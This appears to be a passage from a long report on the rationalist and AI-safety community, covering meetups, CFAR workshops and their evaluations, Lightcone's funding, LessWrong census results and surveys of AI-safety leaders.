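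Most meetups are just conversation in a café or a park, though some hosts add a little structure. Cape Town's host promised board games, and *San Francisco ACX Meetups Everywhere Spring 2026* (2026) invited people to give short, informal talks on any subject they knew something about. In Copenhagen, Søren Elverlin made existential risk from AI the theme of his April 2026 meetup but left every other topic open. Since he thought the theme worth announcing, AI is presumably not the default topic at these meetups.

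A typical meetup does very little for AI-risk advocacy on the day. It can matter later, because some people who meet there go on to do other things together. The host in Hobart, for instance, planned to combine the spring 2026 meetup with the local effective altruism group, which had grown out of an earlier *Astral Codex Ten* meetup.

### Berkeley, London and Copenhagen

In most cities the community takes up an occasional afternoon, but in Berkeley it can take up most of a person's life. Many rationalists there live in shared homes they call group houses, as the SL4 memoirist did. Every December, Bay Area rationalists hold a secular winter solstice, an evening of songs and speeches in which the lights go down and later come back up. They also have Lighthaven, a campus of about 30,000 square feet that Lightcone converted from an old hotel in the middle of Berkeley.

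London also has regular meetups, and rationalists in Britain have found inexpensive ways to spend several days together. *Blackpool Applied Rationality Unconference 2025* (2025) offered four days of CFAR-style exercises for £120, including food and a bed. The venue was the EA Hotel, which houses effective altruists in a seaside town more than 200 miles from London. Unconferences keep costs down because participants run many of the sessions.

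Copenhagen's group, like most groups outside the English-speaking world, advertises on LessWrong in English, and anyone who tires of it can skip the Saturday meeting. In Berkeley, the same few people may be someone's housemates, colleagues and referees. This makes it much easier to be introduced to someone who works on AI safety, but it also makes falling out with people much more damaging.

### What happens at a CFAR workshop

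A participant complained in *My experience of the 2025 CFAR Workshop* that there was surprisingly little online about what happens at one. CFAR's announcements do give the outline, which has hardly changed over the years. About 25 guests arrive on a Wednesday evening, usually share bedrooms in a large house with the staff, and leave on Sunday night or Monday morning. They take classes with many exercises in pairs, and keep talking over meals and into the evening.

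In 2025 CFAR charged $5,000 for a workshop to people earning over $170,000 a year and $2,000 to those who were under 25 or earned less than $75,000, with a sliding scale in between. The fee covers room and board, and participants who decide two weeks later that the workshop wasn't worth it can ask for a refund. From 2012 to 2020 the price was $3,900, which CFAR calculates was worth about $5,500 in 2025 dollars at the start of that period. CFAR advises people with a history of mania or psychosis not to attend, or at least to talk to their psychiatrist first. It also advises against attending for people who hate being told how to think by people who don't understand them.

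Goal factoring is one of the classic techniques, and Anna Salamon, who runs CFAR, demonstrated it on her own workshop when she announced its return. The first step is to list the reasons for doing something. A person might come to a workshop to help the rationality movement, take a break from daily life, or get better at forming true beliefs. The second step is to ask what else would serve each reason. Someone who wants to help the movement could start a meetup or give money to Lightcone, someone who wants a break could go camping with friends, and someone who wants better judgement could write regular reviews of how their plans are going. The last step is to compare these alternatives with the original plan. A person with only one of the reasons may well find a cheaper way to satisfy it, while someone with all three may still prefer the workshop.

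Questing, which took up three and a half hours of the last full day in November 2025, is more of a group exercise. Participants work in pairs. One is the "hero", who picks any problem to work on, and the other is the "sidekick", who helps for about ten minutes in whatever way the hero asks. They then take a short break to breathe and reflect, and people take turns in the two roles. According to CFAR, participants rated questing above every other activity. Earlier versions had left many people feeling hurried or even attacked, which Salamon attributes more to the staff's attitude than to the timetable.

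CFAR has tried to find out whether its workshops improve people's judgement by studying its own participants. For AI-risk advocacy, who came and whom the staff encouraged matter at least as much as any improvement in judgement.

### CFAR as a recruiter

Before 2020 CFAR ran about sixty retreats of four days or longer, and about 1,900 people attended its longer programmes. Some of them moved to the Bay Area to work at MIRI, and others helped found the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI and other large-scale risks. Salamon's later account suggests that when CFAR turned to AI safety in 2016, it was mostly making an existing preference official.

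She wrote in December 2025 that she was frightened about AI all the time in those years, and that this affected which guests she thought worth inviting back. She looked for people with mathematics or computer science who thought somewhat as MIRI did, and for people who might donate, organise other alumni or spread the culture. She was too tired to take much interest in people who were good at other things. Other staff often judged people the same way, and she thought this made the alumni community narrower.

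This confirms much of what the lawyer who objected in 2016 had predicted, though not the worst of it. Salamon admits to favouring certain people and to claiming more authority than she now thinks CFAR deserved, but she doesn't say that the techniques themselves were slanted, as the lawyer had feared. Her account is fairly credible because it goes against her own interest, but it comes from an appeal for money to run a new and better CFAR, so she had some reason to be hard on the old one.

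CFAR's finances made it difficult to stay neutral between causes. Most of its donations between 2012 and 2020 came from people worried about AI, who gave because CFAR found recruits for MIRI or because they expected it to help in some other way. Effective altruists also paid a significant share of the workshop fees. *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality* records a two-year grant of $1,035,000 in July 2016 from Open Philanthropy, a large funder close to effective altruism. If the staff had treated every cause alike, they would have had to explain to their main donors why CFAR was no longer supplying recruits.

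A former employee who spent three years at CFAR gave a harsher account in the comments on the 2025 announcement. He said that some staff often had undisclosed agendas, and that he would discourage his friends and family from going. He thought more than 95% of participants had been fine, and that the exceptions were people the staff believed they could use. He declined to give details, so it is unclear whether this had anything to do with AI. But selecting people for a cause at a retreat that invites them to rethink their lives carries the risk he describes, even when the cause is good.

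CFAR said it "went pretty quiet" after 2020. It held experimental workshops in Prague in 2022 and a short trial at a summer camp (Kingsley, 2025, *June 2025 Experimental Mini-Workshop*), then returned to full workshops in November 2025 and January 2026. *Upcoming CFAR Workshop* (Kingsley and pregreene, 2026) announced another for 30 September to 4 October 2026. About two-thirds of the teaching is the old material. All the instructors are now very part-time, partly because Salamon thinks the full-time work was bad for them, and partly so that they can consider closing CFAR without losing their livelihoods.

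Salamon no longer wants to run the kind of workshop that picks out people for a cause. She also asked everyone to say "A Center for Applied Rationality" instead of "the Center", so that CFAR would not look like the one official place for the subject. She relented when readers pointed out that this was often awkward grammar. The new CFAR hasn't yet found a reliable source of income. It received $150,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and $166,000 from a private donor in 2025, and then missed its fundraising goal.

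### What Lightcone runs and who pays for it

As CFAR withdrew, Lightcone Infrastructure took over much of its role. Oliver Habryka, whose team had rebuilt LessWrong in 2017, leads Lightcone. It operated under CFAR's charitable status for years before becoming a separate charity. A core team of about seven runs LessWrong, Lighthaven and the AI Alignment Forum, a site for research on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

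The Alignment Forum made it easier for newcomers to learn about AI alignment. Lightcone Infrastructure's *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people*, a fundraising appeal from late 2024, estimates that in 2017 a newcomer needed more than 200 hours to understand the field from public material, because much of the knowledge was shared only in conversations with a few researchers. By 2020, Habryka says, 20 to 30 hours of reading was enough for many people to get started. Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind, judged that the forum had improved the field's teaching materials "from 0.1 to 3 out of 10".

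Lightcone bought the hotel that became Lighthaven for $16.5 million and spent about $6 million renovating it. Habryka designed it around small indoor and outdoor nooks for up to about eight people, because conversations in the corridors of ordinary conference centres tend to grow until most people are only listening. In one year it hosted more than 35 programmes and large events. Its biggest customer in 2025 was MATS, which trains new AI-safety researchers. MATS paid about $1.2 million for five months there but is moving to its own building. Lightcone organises only a few of the events itself, including LessOnline, a yearly festival for bloggers that drew over 600 people in 2025.

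According to Lightcone Infrastructure, Lighthaven cost about $3.6 million in 2025, including $1 million of mortgage interest, and earned about $3.2 million. Donors gave a total of $3.1 million, which covered the $400,000 shortfall, about $1.7 million for LessWrong and Lightcone's other projects, and $1 million of interest deferred from the year before. In December 2025 Habryka wrote that Lightcone had less than a month's money left, and that he expected to close it and sell Lighthaven if he couldn't raise $1.4 million. Lightcone evidently survived at least until the spring, when the LessWrong team was helping with the meetups.

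Lightcone was short of money because it had lost two of its three largest funders. One was the FTX Future Fund, the charitable arm of a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in November 2022. It had given Lightcone around $4 million, most of which Lightcone had already spent. The people managing the bankruptcy sued to recover the money for FTX's creditors. Lightcone settled, returned about half of what it had received, and spent another 15% on legal fees. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and the main donor behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund, helped provide $1.7 million for the settlement as an advance on his future gifts. He expects to pay only half of what the fund's advisers recommend for Lightcone until he has held back $1.29 million.

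Open Philanthropy's *Lightcone Infrastructure General Support 2023* (2023) records two grants totalling $2.96 million over two years, of which $370,000 was an "exit grant" for Lightcone's work outside LessWrong and new projects. Most of Open Philanthropy's money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna. Good Ventures then stopped funding any work that involved building up the rationalist community. Habryka says the reason was the harm to Moskovitz's reputation, and that Open Philanthropy's staff still thought LessWrong well worth funding.

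Habryka has an obvious interest in that explanation, but Eli Rose, who had worked on the grants at Open Philanthropy, partly supports it. Rose said that Good Ventures left the field before his team had decided whether to keep funding Lightcone, and that he personally thought LessWrong had done a lot of good for AI safety. If Habryka is right about the motive, the rationalists' reputation led a major funder that shared Lightcone's worry about AI to stop supporting it. Together, the losses cut Lightcone's annual spending from about $8 million to about $3 million.

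Individuals have made up some of the difference. Vitalik Buterin and Jed McCaleb, who both made their fortunes in cryptocurrency, gave $1 million each in 2023, and Scott Alexander gave $100,000. A member known as drethelin gave $150,000, and Lightcone named a garden after him.

Lightcone also worked with the Survival and Flourishing Fund to build the S-Process, software that helps donors allocate grants. Many evaluators judge applications separately, and the software combines their judgements with the wishes of several donors. Donors have used it to distribute over $100 million in five years, far more than Lightcone has ever spent on itself.

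### From reader to AI-safety worker

One donor whose comments Lightcone reprinted described how he went from reader to researcher. He was then a philosophy student at the University of North Carolina and is almost certainly Daniel Kokotajlo, who now leads a forecasting group called AI Futures. He first heard about advanced AI, existential risk and effective altruism from the original LessWrong, and tried to discuss them with students and professors at his university, with limited success. On the rebuilt site he could post an idea and get replies quickly, whereas an academic paper took him ten times as long to write and then years to publish.

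Kokotajlo became known in the field through his posts. In March 2021 he published one on what AI developers could do with a trillion times more computing power, and another researcher called it the best single way to forecast when powerful AI would arrive. He worked at OpenAI from 2022 to 2024, and in April 2025 his group published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of how AI might develop and escape control. Alexander helped write it, and Lightcone built the website. Habryka reports more than 9 million views.

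Kokotajlo found his subject, an audience and a reputation through LessWrong, and people he met through it later helped him reach the public. No one had to recruit him the way CFAR once recruited people for MIRI. His case is unusually successful, though, and it comes from a fundraising appeal, which is likely to feature successes. Habryka thinks that becoming an active contributor, "when it happens", usually takes a reader three or four years of meeting people and talking the ideas over in person.

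Open Philanthropy's 2023 survey covers more typical cases. It went to about 350 people who Open Philanthropy thought were doing promising work on catastrophic risks, and asked which influences had mattered most to them. Each could name four. About 125 named 80,000 Hours (a careers service in the effective altruism movement), 90 named university groups and 70 named effective altruism conferences. About 45 named Yudkowsky's writing, 40 named the rest of LessWrong and 15 named Lightcone's other work. By then, effective altruism was apparently bringing in more people than the rationalists were, although some of those who ran the university groups may have started on LessWrong. Rose warned that the survey was bad at detecting harm, because things had worked out for the people who responded. It would have missed anyone who had read LessWrong, disliked it and avoided AI safety for that reason.

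An introduction to the argument about AI can also leave people more excited than afraid. Habryka argues that ideas from LessWrong have heavily influenced the leaders of at least four of the five biggest AI companies. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, posted on the site in its early days and credits Yudkowsky with getting him to work on general AI. Ilya Sutskever attended a CFAR workshop with Habryka in 2015, the year he helped found OpenAI. Legg and Sutskever both went on to build the technology that Yudkowsky was warning about.

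Some of the evidence for Lightcone's usefulness is rather circular. In March 2022 the essayist Gwern Branwen published a story about an AI taking over the world, and Lightcone's appeal quotes a reader who called it very influential. Branwen wrote it at a retreat that Lightcone hosted, partly because people there found it hard to picture such a takeover, and the reader had been a fellow in free office space that Lightcone ran. Habryka points this out himself, as proof that the story would not have existed without Lightcone. It is good evidence for that, but weak evidence of how people outside the community received the story.

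Kokotajlo, if the comment is his, gave $10,000 despite a more basic doubt. He wondered whether the fate of humanity might depend on who warns politicians, "Esteemed professors like Hinton and Bengio, or nerdy weirdos like many of us here?" If so, he thought, the warning's association with the second group might outweigh all the good Lightcone had done, and it would have been better if LessWrong had never existed.

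### Whether anyone is in charge

Lightcone comes closest to being the community's organising body, at least as it describes itself. Habryka writes that it considers itself responsible for the "end-to-end effectiveness" of the rationality and AI-safety community, and tries to step in wherever coordination has failed. It has some real power, since its staff can ban people from LessWrong and choose which events to hold at Lighthaven, and Habryka helps manage a grant fund.

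Lightcone can't expel anyone from a community that has no membership roll, and it can't tell Elverlin what to discuss in Copenhagen. People in the community criticise it freely. Mikhail Samin has advised people not to donate, arguing that Habryka puts personal conflicts above shared goals. Another commenter wants Lightcone to split into two or three organisations, and thinks LessWrong's weighted voting encourages groupthink. Lightcone is an "organising body" in the sense that it provides things other people use to organise themselves, but it isn't a headquarters with a membership that follows instructions.

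People coordinate when they agree on a plan or procedure and act differently because of it. Acquaintance alone is not coordination, though the two are easy to confuse in a place where so many people know one another. The twice-yearly meetups fit this definition, even though their plan is little more than a form and a list. The S-Process and *AI 2027* also fit. Kokotajlo's group paid Lightcone about $100,000 for its work on the *AI 2027* website, less than the work cost, and Habryka helped promote the scenario although he thought its forecasts put powerful AI too early. In 2025 Lightcone also worked with MIRI on the launch of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book about AI.

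People who share a house, a friend or a conference hall aren't necessarily running a joint campaign. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has spoken at an event at Lighthaven, but that isn't evidence that he and MIRI are campaigning together. Friendship can still affect where money goes, so the Survival and Flourishing Fund makes its evaluators stand aside when they are too close to an applicant. Roughly half of them usually have to stand aside when Lightcone applies.

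In October 2025, Lightcone built a website in a week for *Deciding to Win*, a report on how the Democratic Party could win more elections. The report's team later asked Habryka to add a note to his fundraising appeal saying that they had hired Lightcone only because it could build a good website quickly, and that hiring it did not imply support for its other activities or its philosophy.

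## What surveys of members show

The rationalist community has no membership list, so information about who belongs to it comes from people who volunteer it. Scott Alexander posted the first LessWrong census in 2009 and ran it until 2014. Other users then ran it for a while, and since 2022 it has been run by Skyler, the Meetups Czar, under the username Screwtape. Alexander also surveys the readers of his own blog and gets far more responses.

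| Year | LessWrong census | Alexander's reader survey |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 166 | – |
| 2011 | 1,090 | – |
| 2012 | 1,195 | – |
| 2013 | 1,636 | – |
| 2014 | 1,503 | 649 |
| 2016 | 3,083 | – |
| 2017 | about 300 | 5,500 |
| 2018 | – | 8,077 |
| 2019 | – | 8,171 |
| 2020 | 61 | 8,043 |
| 2022 | 186 | 7,341 |
| 2023 | 558 | – |
| 2024 | 279 | 5,982 |
| 2025 | no results by June 2026 | 5,975 |

### Why the counts don't measure the community

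These numbers are a poor measure of the community's size. Responses doubled between 2014 and 2016, even though the forum was in its long slump in 2016. That year's organisers called their questionnaire a "diaspora survey" and aimed it at people who had scattered to other sites, which probably explains much of the record response. By 2020 responses had fallen 98%, to 61, but these came from a demographic survey that a single user posted in June.

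The number of responses to the census depends heavily on publicity. In 2023 Skyler asked podcasters and other people with a following to announce it on different days, then watched for jumps in responses. The podcast *The Bayesian Conspiracy* worked best. The next December Skyler was busy, advertised less and got half as many responses. Nearly all of the loss was among newcomers to the census. The number of people who said they had taken an earlier one fell only from 166 to 140, while the number who said they hadn't fell from 349 to 119. A poorly advertised census is therefore weighted towards regular respondents, and some apparent changes in the community from one year to the next will only reflect changes in who heard about the census.

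Keeping a survey open for longer adds few responses. Screwtape's *2022 Survey Results* (2023) reports that 172 of its 186 responses arrived in the first of four weeks. It also reports that 88 respondents, or 48%, had taken Alexander's 2022 survey, where they made up just over 1% of the sample. The two surveys could therefore agree partly because they include some of the same people, and adding their totals counts those people twice.

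Skyler opened the 2025 census on 7 December 2025 and hoped to publish an analysis in late January. LessWrong's list of survey posts, *Surveys*, still had no results for it in June 2026, so the 2024 census is the latest with figures.

### Who answers

Respondents in 2024 had a median age of 31, and half were between 25 and 37. Of the 274 people who gave their sex at birth, 251 were male. By gender, 81% were cisgender men, 7% cisgender women, 5% transgender women and 4% non-binary. About half lived in the United States, and 78% were white and non-Hispanic. About 58% worked or studied in computing, including 15% in AI. Nearly four in five were atheists. More than half preferred monogamy, and 20% preferred polyamory.

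As the closest label for their politics, 36% chose "liberal", 28% "libertarian", 18% "social democrat" and 5% "conservative". Three people out of 258 chose "reactionary". The first figure is hard to interpret because half of the respondents live outside the United States, and "liberal" can mean something quite different there. Alexander's readers don't seem to be on the American right either. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Survey Results 2025* (2025) put the share with a favourable view of Donald Trump at 7.4%, up from 4.3% a year earlier.

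Most respondents have little to do with the community in person. In 2024, 65% had never been to a LessWrong meetup and 16% went regularly. Only 7% had taken a full CFAR workshop. In 2023, 82% had never visited the Californian community. These figures probably exaggerate how much people take part, because the person who publicises the census also looks after meetups. Among the readers who took Alexander's 2025 survey, about 75% had never been to one of his blog's meetups and 4% went regularly. In 2024, 13% of LessWrong respondents had definitely found a job or an employee through the community.

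Several answers show how committed the sample is. In 2024, 41% said they had read all or nearly all of the Sequences, and 27% had written a post that reached LessWrong's front page. Skyler did not believe at all that the second figure was true of LessWrong users in general, and attributed it to the kind of person who fills in the census.

Respondents also choose which questions to answer. The average IQ reported in 2024 was 137, which would be in roughly the top 1% of the population, but only 66 of the 279 respondents gave a score. People who did badly on a test have less reason to remember or report their score, so the average may be right for those 66 people and still be too high for the other respondents. The figure needs particular care because critics already suspect the community of thinking itself cleverer than other people.

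Alexander's survey is larger, but it covers a different population. In 2025, 13% of his readers said they were rationalists or "Less Wrongers", 44% said "sorta" and 44% said no. The 13% were 700 people, two and a half times the whole LessWrong census for 2024. Including the "sorta" group raises the total to about 3,100. A critic who treats all of his readers as rationalists is therefore including a large minority who say they aren't. Most of the people who accept the name don't actively use LessWrong, so a defender who counts only active users is leaving them out.

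Alexander's results also show that comments can be a misleading guide to readers' views. The comments on his posts about crime gave him the impression that nearly everyone wanted harsher punishment, but when he asked all his readers, 86% wanted no jail time for a first-time shoplifter. People who comment about AI may differ just as much from those who only read.

LessWrong users mostly accept "rationalist" as a description of themselves. In 2023, 78% rated how well it fitted them at 5 or more on a scale of 1 to 7, compared with 44% for "effective altruist". That year 84% also thought LessWrong had been good for the world. Users were less keen to recommend the site to a friend or colleague. In 2024 the median score for doing so was 7 out of 10, but 47% gave it 6 or less. When Skyler asked for the worst thing about LessWrong, the answers included its reputation, insularity and too much AI.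 Skyler used a language model to summarise the answers and gave no count, so it is unclear how many members were worried about what outsiders think.

### How they found the community

In 2013 about a quarter of respondents said they had found the community through *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*. Yudkowsky finished the story in 2015, but it was still the most common answer in 2023 (28%) and 2024 (22%). Links from Alexander's blogs came second in 2024 with 17%, followed by friends with 13%. Effective altruism sites accounted for 5%. Among the newest members, nine had come through Alexander and eight through the story, a difference too small to show that the story has lost its lead.

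Press coverage seems to bring hardly anyone to LessWrong. In the 2023 census, five respondents, or 1%, had found the site through a favourable news story. The census cannot measure how many readers an unfavourable story kept away, since they would not have taken it.

The Harry Potter figures measure how people found LessWrong, so they don't show that a fan novel built the AI-safety field. Someone who enjoys the novel may join the site to talk about probability and never work on AI, and a person who reads a single post about AI at work may never hear of the novel.

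### How worried members are about AI

Recent censuses don't directly measure p(doom), the probability a person assigns to AI causing extinction or something comparable. The closest question is about any catastrophe that kills more than 90% of humanity before 2100, including a pandemic or nuclear war. In 2024 the median answer was 30%. A quarter of respondents said 10% or less, and a quarter said 65% or more.

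Members probably did not become much less frightened between 2023 and 2024, even though the median answer fell sharply from 65%. The heading of the 2023 question named a catastrophe, but the text below it asked for the chance of reaching 2100 without one. If members answered the text, 65% means a 35% chance of catastrophe, which is close to the result for 2024, when Skyler had fixed the question. Some people may have answered the heading instead, and nobody can now separate their answers from the rest.

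Members' forecasts of when powerful AI will arrive show a larger change. The median year for the singularity was 2040 in both 2023 and 2024. In 2022 the typical respondent already gave an earlier date than three-quarters of respondents had given in 2016. Skyler thinks rapid AI progress in those years probably explains the shift. This is plausible, but the 2016 and 2022 samples differed so much in size and origin that some of the shift could come from who answered.

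### Surveys of people who work on AI safety

AE Studio, a company interested in alignment research, ran two surveys in spring 2024, one of alignment researchers and one of effective altruists. *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* (Berg, 2024) reports that about 375 people across both surveys answered questions about their backgrounds, personalities and opinions of the field. The company donated $40 to charities, including AI-safety organisations, for each eligible response, giving more than $10,000 in total.

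The donations were a sensible way to get busy people to take part, but they appeal most to people who already want those organisations to have more money, and less to researchers who think little of the AI-safety movement. Berg called the project exploratory and wanted narrower studies to follow. That caution is right because the questionnaire allows so many comparisons. If someone tests 100 unrelated comparisons at the usual 5% threshold, about five will look significant by chance. The surveys are also more than two years old, and they divided people into alignment researchers and effective altruists, so a rationalist could have been in either group.

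A more recent survey, from February 2026, covers people with more influence. The organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in the field, surveyed attendees beforehand, and 59 agreed to share their answers publicly. Their median estimate of the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and the mean was 34%. Answers ranged from 5% to 95%, and nine people said 70% or more.

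The summit question behind the 25% median covered disempowerment as well as extinction and didn't specify AI as the cause, so the figure isn't an estimate of the chance that AI will kill everyone. Respondents also disagreed about what "disempowerment" meant. One put extinction below 10% but thought there was a significant chance that people would permanently lose control of the future. Another didn't count a future as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on it. The median is also hard to compare with the 30% from the LessWrong census, because machines ruling over eight billion living people would count as a disaster at the summit but not in the census.

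Of the 59 leaders, 43 wanted more work on preventing people from using AI to seize power, for example to set up a permanent authoritarian state. Overall, the leaders leaned slightly towards less work on AI systems taking over by themselves, the danger that Yudkowsky's institute became known for warning about, though those who expected AI to be capable of doing nearly all jobs by 2032 leaned towards more. Advocacy and policy were among their top choices for significant new resources, while only 15% picked technical safety research.

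Respondents may still have worried about AI takeover. They were asked where additional effort should go, and someone could think takeover the greatest danger but believe that enough people were already working on it. A critic of the survey suspected that the organisers had influenced the result by inviting people from a cluster of like-minded organisations and giving them memos arguing for more attention to human power grabs. According to the critic, the organisers then reported these people's agreement as the view of the field's leaders. One of the organisers replied that many people had probably answered before reading the memos, and that the invitations did reflect a focus on existential risk.

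Another critic listed several groups that the invitations might have missed, including people close to MIRI, campaigners for a pause in AI development and academic machine-learning researchers. An attendee thought about half of these groups were decently represented. If few people close to MIRI took part, the survey is a poor guide to what the most alarmed rationalists think, and the median would probably have been higher with more of them.

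### The community's share of the field

In the 2024 LessWrong census, 62 people, or 24% of those who answered, considered themselves members of the AI alignment community, and another 29% said "sorta". The share of AI-safety workers who are rationalists could be far higher or lower than 24%. Calculating it would require the total numbers of rationalists and AI-safety workers, which no survey supplies. The census figure also doesn't show how many respondents work in AI safety, since people can feel they belong to the community without having a job in it.

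None of the workforce surveys took a random sample of the field. AE Studio surveyed volunteers, the summit's organisers surveyed their guests, and Open Philanthropy, in its 2023 survey of influences, approached people whose work it thought promising. The Open Philanthropy survey is still the most useful for this question. About 45 people named Yudkowsky's writing and about 40 named the rest of LessWrong. Depending on how many gave both answers, about 45 to 85 people named at least one, or 13% to 24% of the roughly 350 people approached. Respondents could name only four influences, so others may have read LessWrong and left it out. Some of those who named it may never have called themselves rationalists.

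## Tests of whether rationalist practice improves judgement

Scott Alexander was among the first to doubt that studying rationality helps people much. In 2009, when Yudkowsky was telling LessWrong's new members that rationalists should win, Alexander distinguished ordinary good sense from "x-rationality", the techniques someone learns from LessWrong beyond the reasoning of an intelligent person who knows some science. He agreed that ordinary good sense is hugely useful, but guessed that x-rationality's correlation with practical success was about 0.1, or perhaps 0.2 in a business like finance. At 0.1, differences in x-rationality would account for only 1% of the variation in success (0.1² = 0.01).

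Another member had recently asked people what they had gained from the techniques. Only a handful answered, and few of their answers were practical. Alexander thought even these probably overstated the gains, because people who have spent months on a subject want to believe it helped. He suggested several reasons why the gains were small. Many people know what they ought to do but lack the willpower to do it. People who are careless about politics or religion are often careful enough about their own business. Explicit reasoning may also be no more use for some skills than calculus is to a pool player. He then noted his own conscious decisions for a few days, and found that he almost never applied x-rationality to them and did not reliably follow it when he did.

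One commenter replied that intelligent people often make predictable mistakes, such as trying to persuade others with reasons that matter only to themselves. Another answered that a short reminder about that mistake would work about as well as reading hundreds of posts on reasoning. A better reply described a world in which people can get rich only by winning the lottery. Sensible people there don't buy tickets, so everyone who is rich is irrational, even though sensible people do better on average. Another commenter thought rationality mostly protects people from large failures, such as joining a cult. If these last two replies are right, looking for famous and successful rationalists is the wrong test, and researchers would need to compare ordinary people who have had the training with similar people who haven't.

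### CFAR's studies of its participants

CFAR once ran a small randomised trial of its workshops. In summer 2012 it randomly chose which of a group of applicants to admit, and surveyed both groups before the workshops and again about a year later. About 50 people took part. Those who attended gained in emotional stability and in general self-efficacy, the belief that one can handle problems as they arise. Random admission is a strength of the study because it should have made the two groups otherwise alike. But CFAR measured many things in few people, which makes chance findings more likely and tends to exaggerate any effect that looks significant.

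CFAR's staff had also interviewed people about intellectual topics and scored how well they reasoned. They gave this up because the scores were unreliable and took a lot of work to produce, so the trial could not show whether anyone's judgement had improved. CFAR didn't write up the results for years, and later admitted that this was a mistake.

In *2015 Longitudinal Study*, Keys surveyed people who attended four-day CFAR workshops between February 2014 and April 2015, about a week before the workshop and again about a year later. He used no control group so that CFAR could have a larger sample. Of the 196 people who completed the first survey, 135 completed the second. He expressed each change as *d*, the average change divided by the standard deviation before the workshop. A *d* of 0.3 would move an average participant up to about the 62nd percentile of the original group.

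| Measure | Change (*d*) | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|
| Effective approaches to projects | 0.45 | yes |
| Emotions help rather than hinder | 0.41 | yes |
| Satisfaction with work, school or career | 0.36 | yes |
| Rate of acquiring useful techniques | 0.34 | yes |
| Conscientiousness | 0.24 | yes |
| Happiness | 0.19 | yes |
| Reasoning puzzle | 0.19 | no |
| Income | 0.05 | no |
| Hours of productive work | −0.10 | no |

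Of the 24 measures, 13 improved significantly, when about one would be expected to by chance. The two largest changes are the easiest to doubt, because participants rated themselves and the workshop teaches that it is good to plan for obstacles and to have emotions that serve one's goals. Some participants may just have learned which answer sounds better, a problem Keys himself raises. Income is less open to this bias and barely changed, though a year may be too short for better habits to affect pay.

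The tests of bias matter most for the claim that rationalists have better judgement. Keys gave each question to half of the participants before the workshop and to the other half afterwards, so that nobody could improve by remembering it. Three of the four tests covered calibration (explained below), anchoring (an irrelevant number pulls someone's estimate towards it) and framing (the form of a question changes the answer). For these three, the sample was too small to detect any bias even before the workshop, so it could hardly have detected an improvement.

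The fourth test was a logic puzzle. Jack, who is married, is looking at Anne, and Anne is looking at George, who is unmarried. Participants had to say whether a married person is looking at an unmarried person. The answer is yes, though it can seem to depend on whether Anne is married. If she is, she is looking at George, who is unmarried, and if she isn't, Jack, who is married, is looking at her. Of those who saw the puzzle before the workshop, 34% got it right, compared with 43% of those who saw it afterwards. Each group had about 60 people, so the true change could plausibly have been anything from a fall of 8 percentage points to a rise of 26.

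Only 14% of participants had solved the same puzzle in an earlier study by the psychologists Maggie Toplak and Keith Stanovich. CFAR's participants did much better than that before attending any classes. Among LessWrong users who took the 2012 census, 46% solved it, about the same as among people who had been through the workshop. The community seems to attract people who are already good at such puzzles.

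Nearly a third of the participants didn't answer the second survey, and they may have been those who benefited least. If none of them had changed, the true effects would be 69% as large, and the 0.45 at the top of the table would fall to about 0.31. Keys thought this too pessimistic. He kept contacting the missing people from the last two workshops until 88% had replied, and the average effect for those workshops was the same as for the whole sample.

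The lack of a control group is a more serious problem. Keys points out that people in their twenties don't usually become happier, and that their conscientiousness normally rises by only about 0.03 a year. But someone who signs up for a workshop on changing their habits may be about to change them anyway, and someone who comes because they feel stuck will often feel less stuck a year later. Keys asked five CFAR staff whether participants tended to arrive at a low point in their lives (−10) or a high one (10). Their answers averaged 0.4, and all five stressed that they were guessing. Commenters suggested comparing participants with people who had wanted to come but couldn't make the dates, but CFAR thought there were too few of them.

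Keys, writing on LessWrong as Dan from CFAR, said that no definitive measure of rationality existed or was likely to exist soon. He used the standard psychological scales mainly as a "sanity check" on whether the workshop was doing something. The results are encouraging by that modest standard, since participants probably did leave with somewhat better habits and more confidence. But the added confidence may do harm as well as good if their judgement hasn't also improved.

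In *Comment reply*, which she labels as personal guesswork, Salamon says CFAR got less far than she had hoped in building an art of rationality that helps with hard problems such as AI. By her account, staff kept or dropped a class according to how useful it seemed to them, how much students liked it and how much it seemed to change the students. They paid too little attention to whether it helped anyone make lasting progress on a problem in the outside world. Checking this is slow, and instructors who skip it can produce appealing new classes much faster.

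Her main example is a technique she invented called internal double crux, in which a person holds a conversation between their abstract beliefs and their gut expectations until the two agree. She modelled it on the way a mathematician keeps questioning a proof until the result feels obvious. CFAR led many people through a 90-minute version about whether the danger from AI was real, and she gave the technique a prominent place in workshops partly because it often persuaded people that the danger was real. One man, whom she calls Bob, had burned out doing AI-safety work. After a session with her, he stopped worrying about the burnout, went back to the work, and burned out again about a year later. She came to think that the technique often helped people talk themselves into things they already wanted to believe.

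This goes further than Salamon's 2025 fundraising appeal, in which she admitted favouring certain guests. The lawyer who objected in 2016 had feared something close to this, that concern about AI would influence which reasoning methods CFAR taught. A few stories like Bob's can't show how often the technique misled people, but they are a good reason not to treat persuading people about AI as a sign that a class works.

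### Forecasting training outside the community

Psychologists outside the community have tested similar training with a much better measure of success. *Developing expert political judgment* (2016) reports experiments from a four-year tournament sponsored by American intelligence agencies, in which five university-based teams competed to make the most accurate daily forecasts on political and economic questions. The winning team, the Good Judgment Project, gave some of its forecasters a short course called CHAMPS KNOW, which taught them, among other things, to ask how often similar events had happened, to adjust their forecasts as news came in, and to review their mistakes.

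The course took less than an hour and improved accuracy by 6% to 11% compared with a control group. Accuracy was measured by Brier score, where lower is better, so a forecaster who would otherwise have averaged 0.20 might average between 0.18 and 0.19. The gain was small, but it showed an improvement in judgement itself, because forecasts were scored against what actually happened and not by whether forecasters felt more rational.

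Much of the course would be familiar to a reader of the Sequences, so the result supports their general idea that people can learn to judge probabilities better. It doesn't show that CFAR's workshops had the same effect, because they last four days and cover far more than forecasting, and CFAR never scored participants on a long series of questions with known answers. The tournament's questions also resolved soon enough for people to learn from them, while people forecasting superhuman AI get much less of that practice.

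### Calibration among LessWrong users

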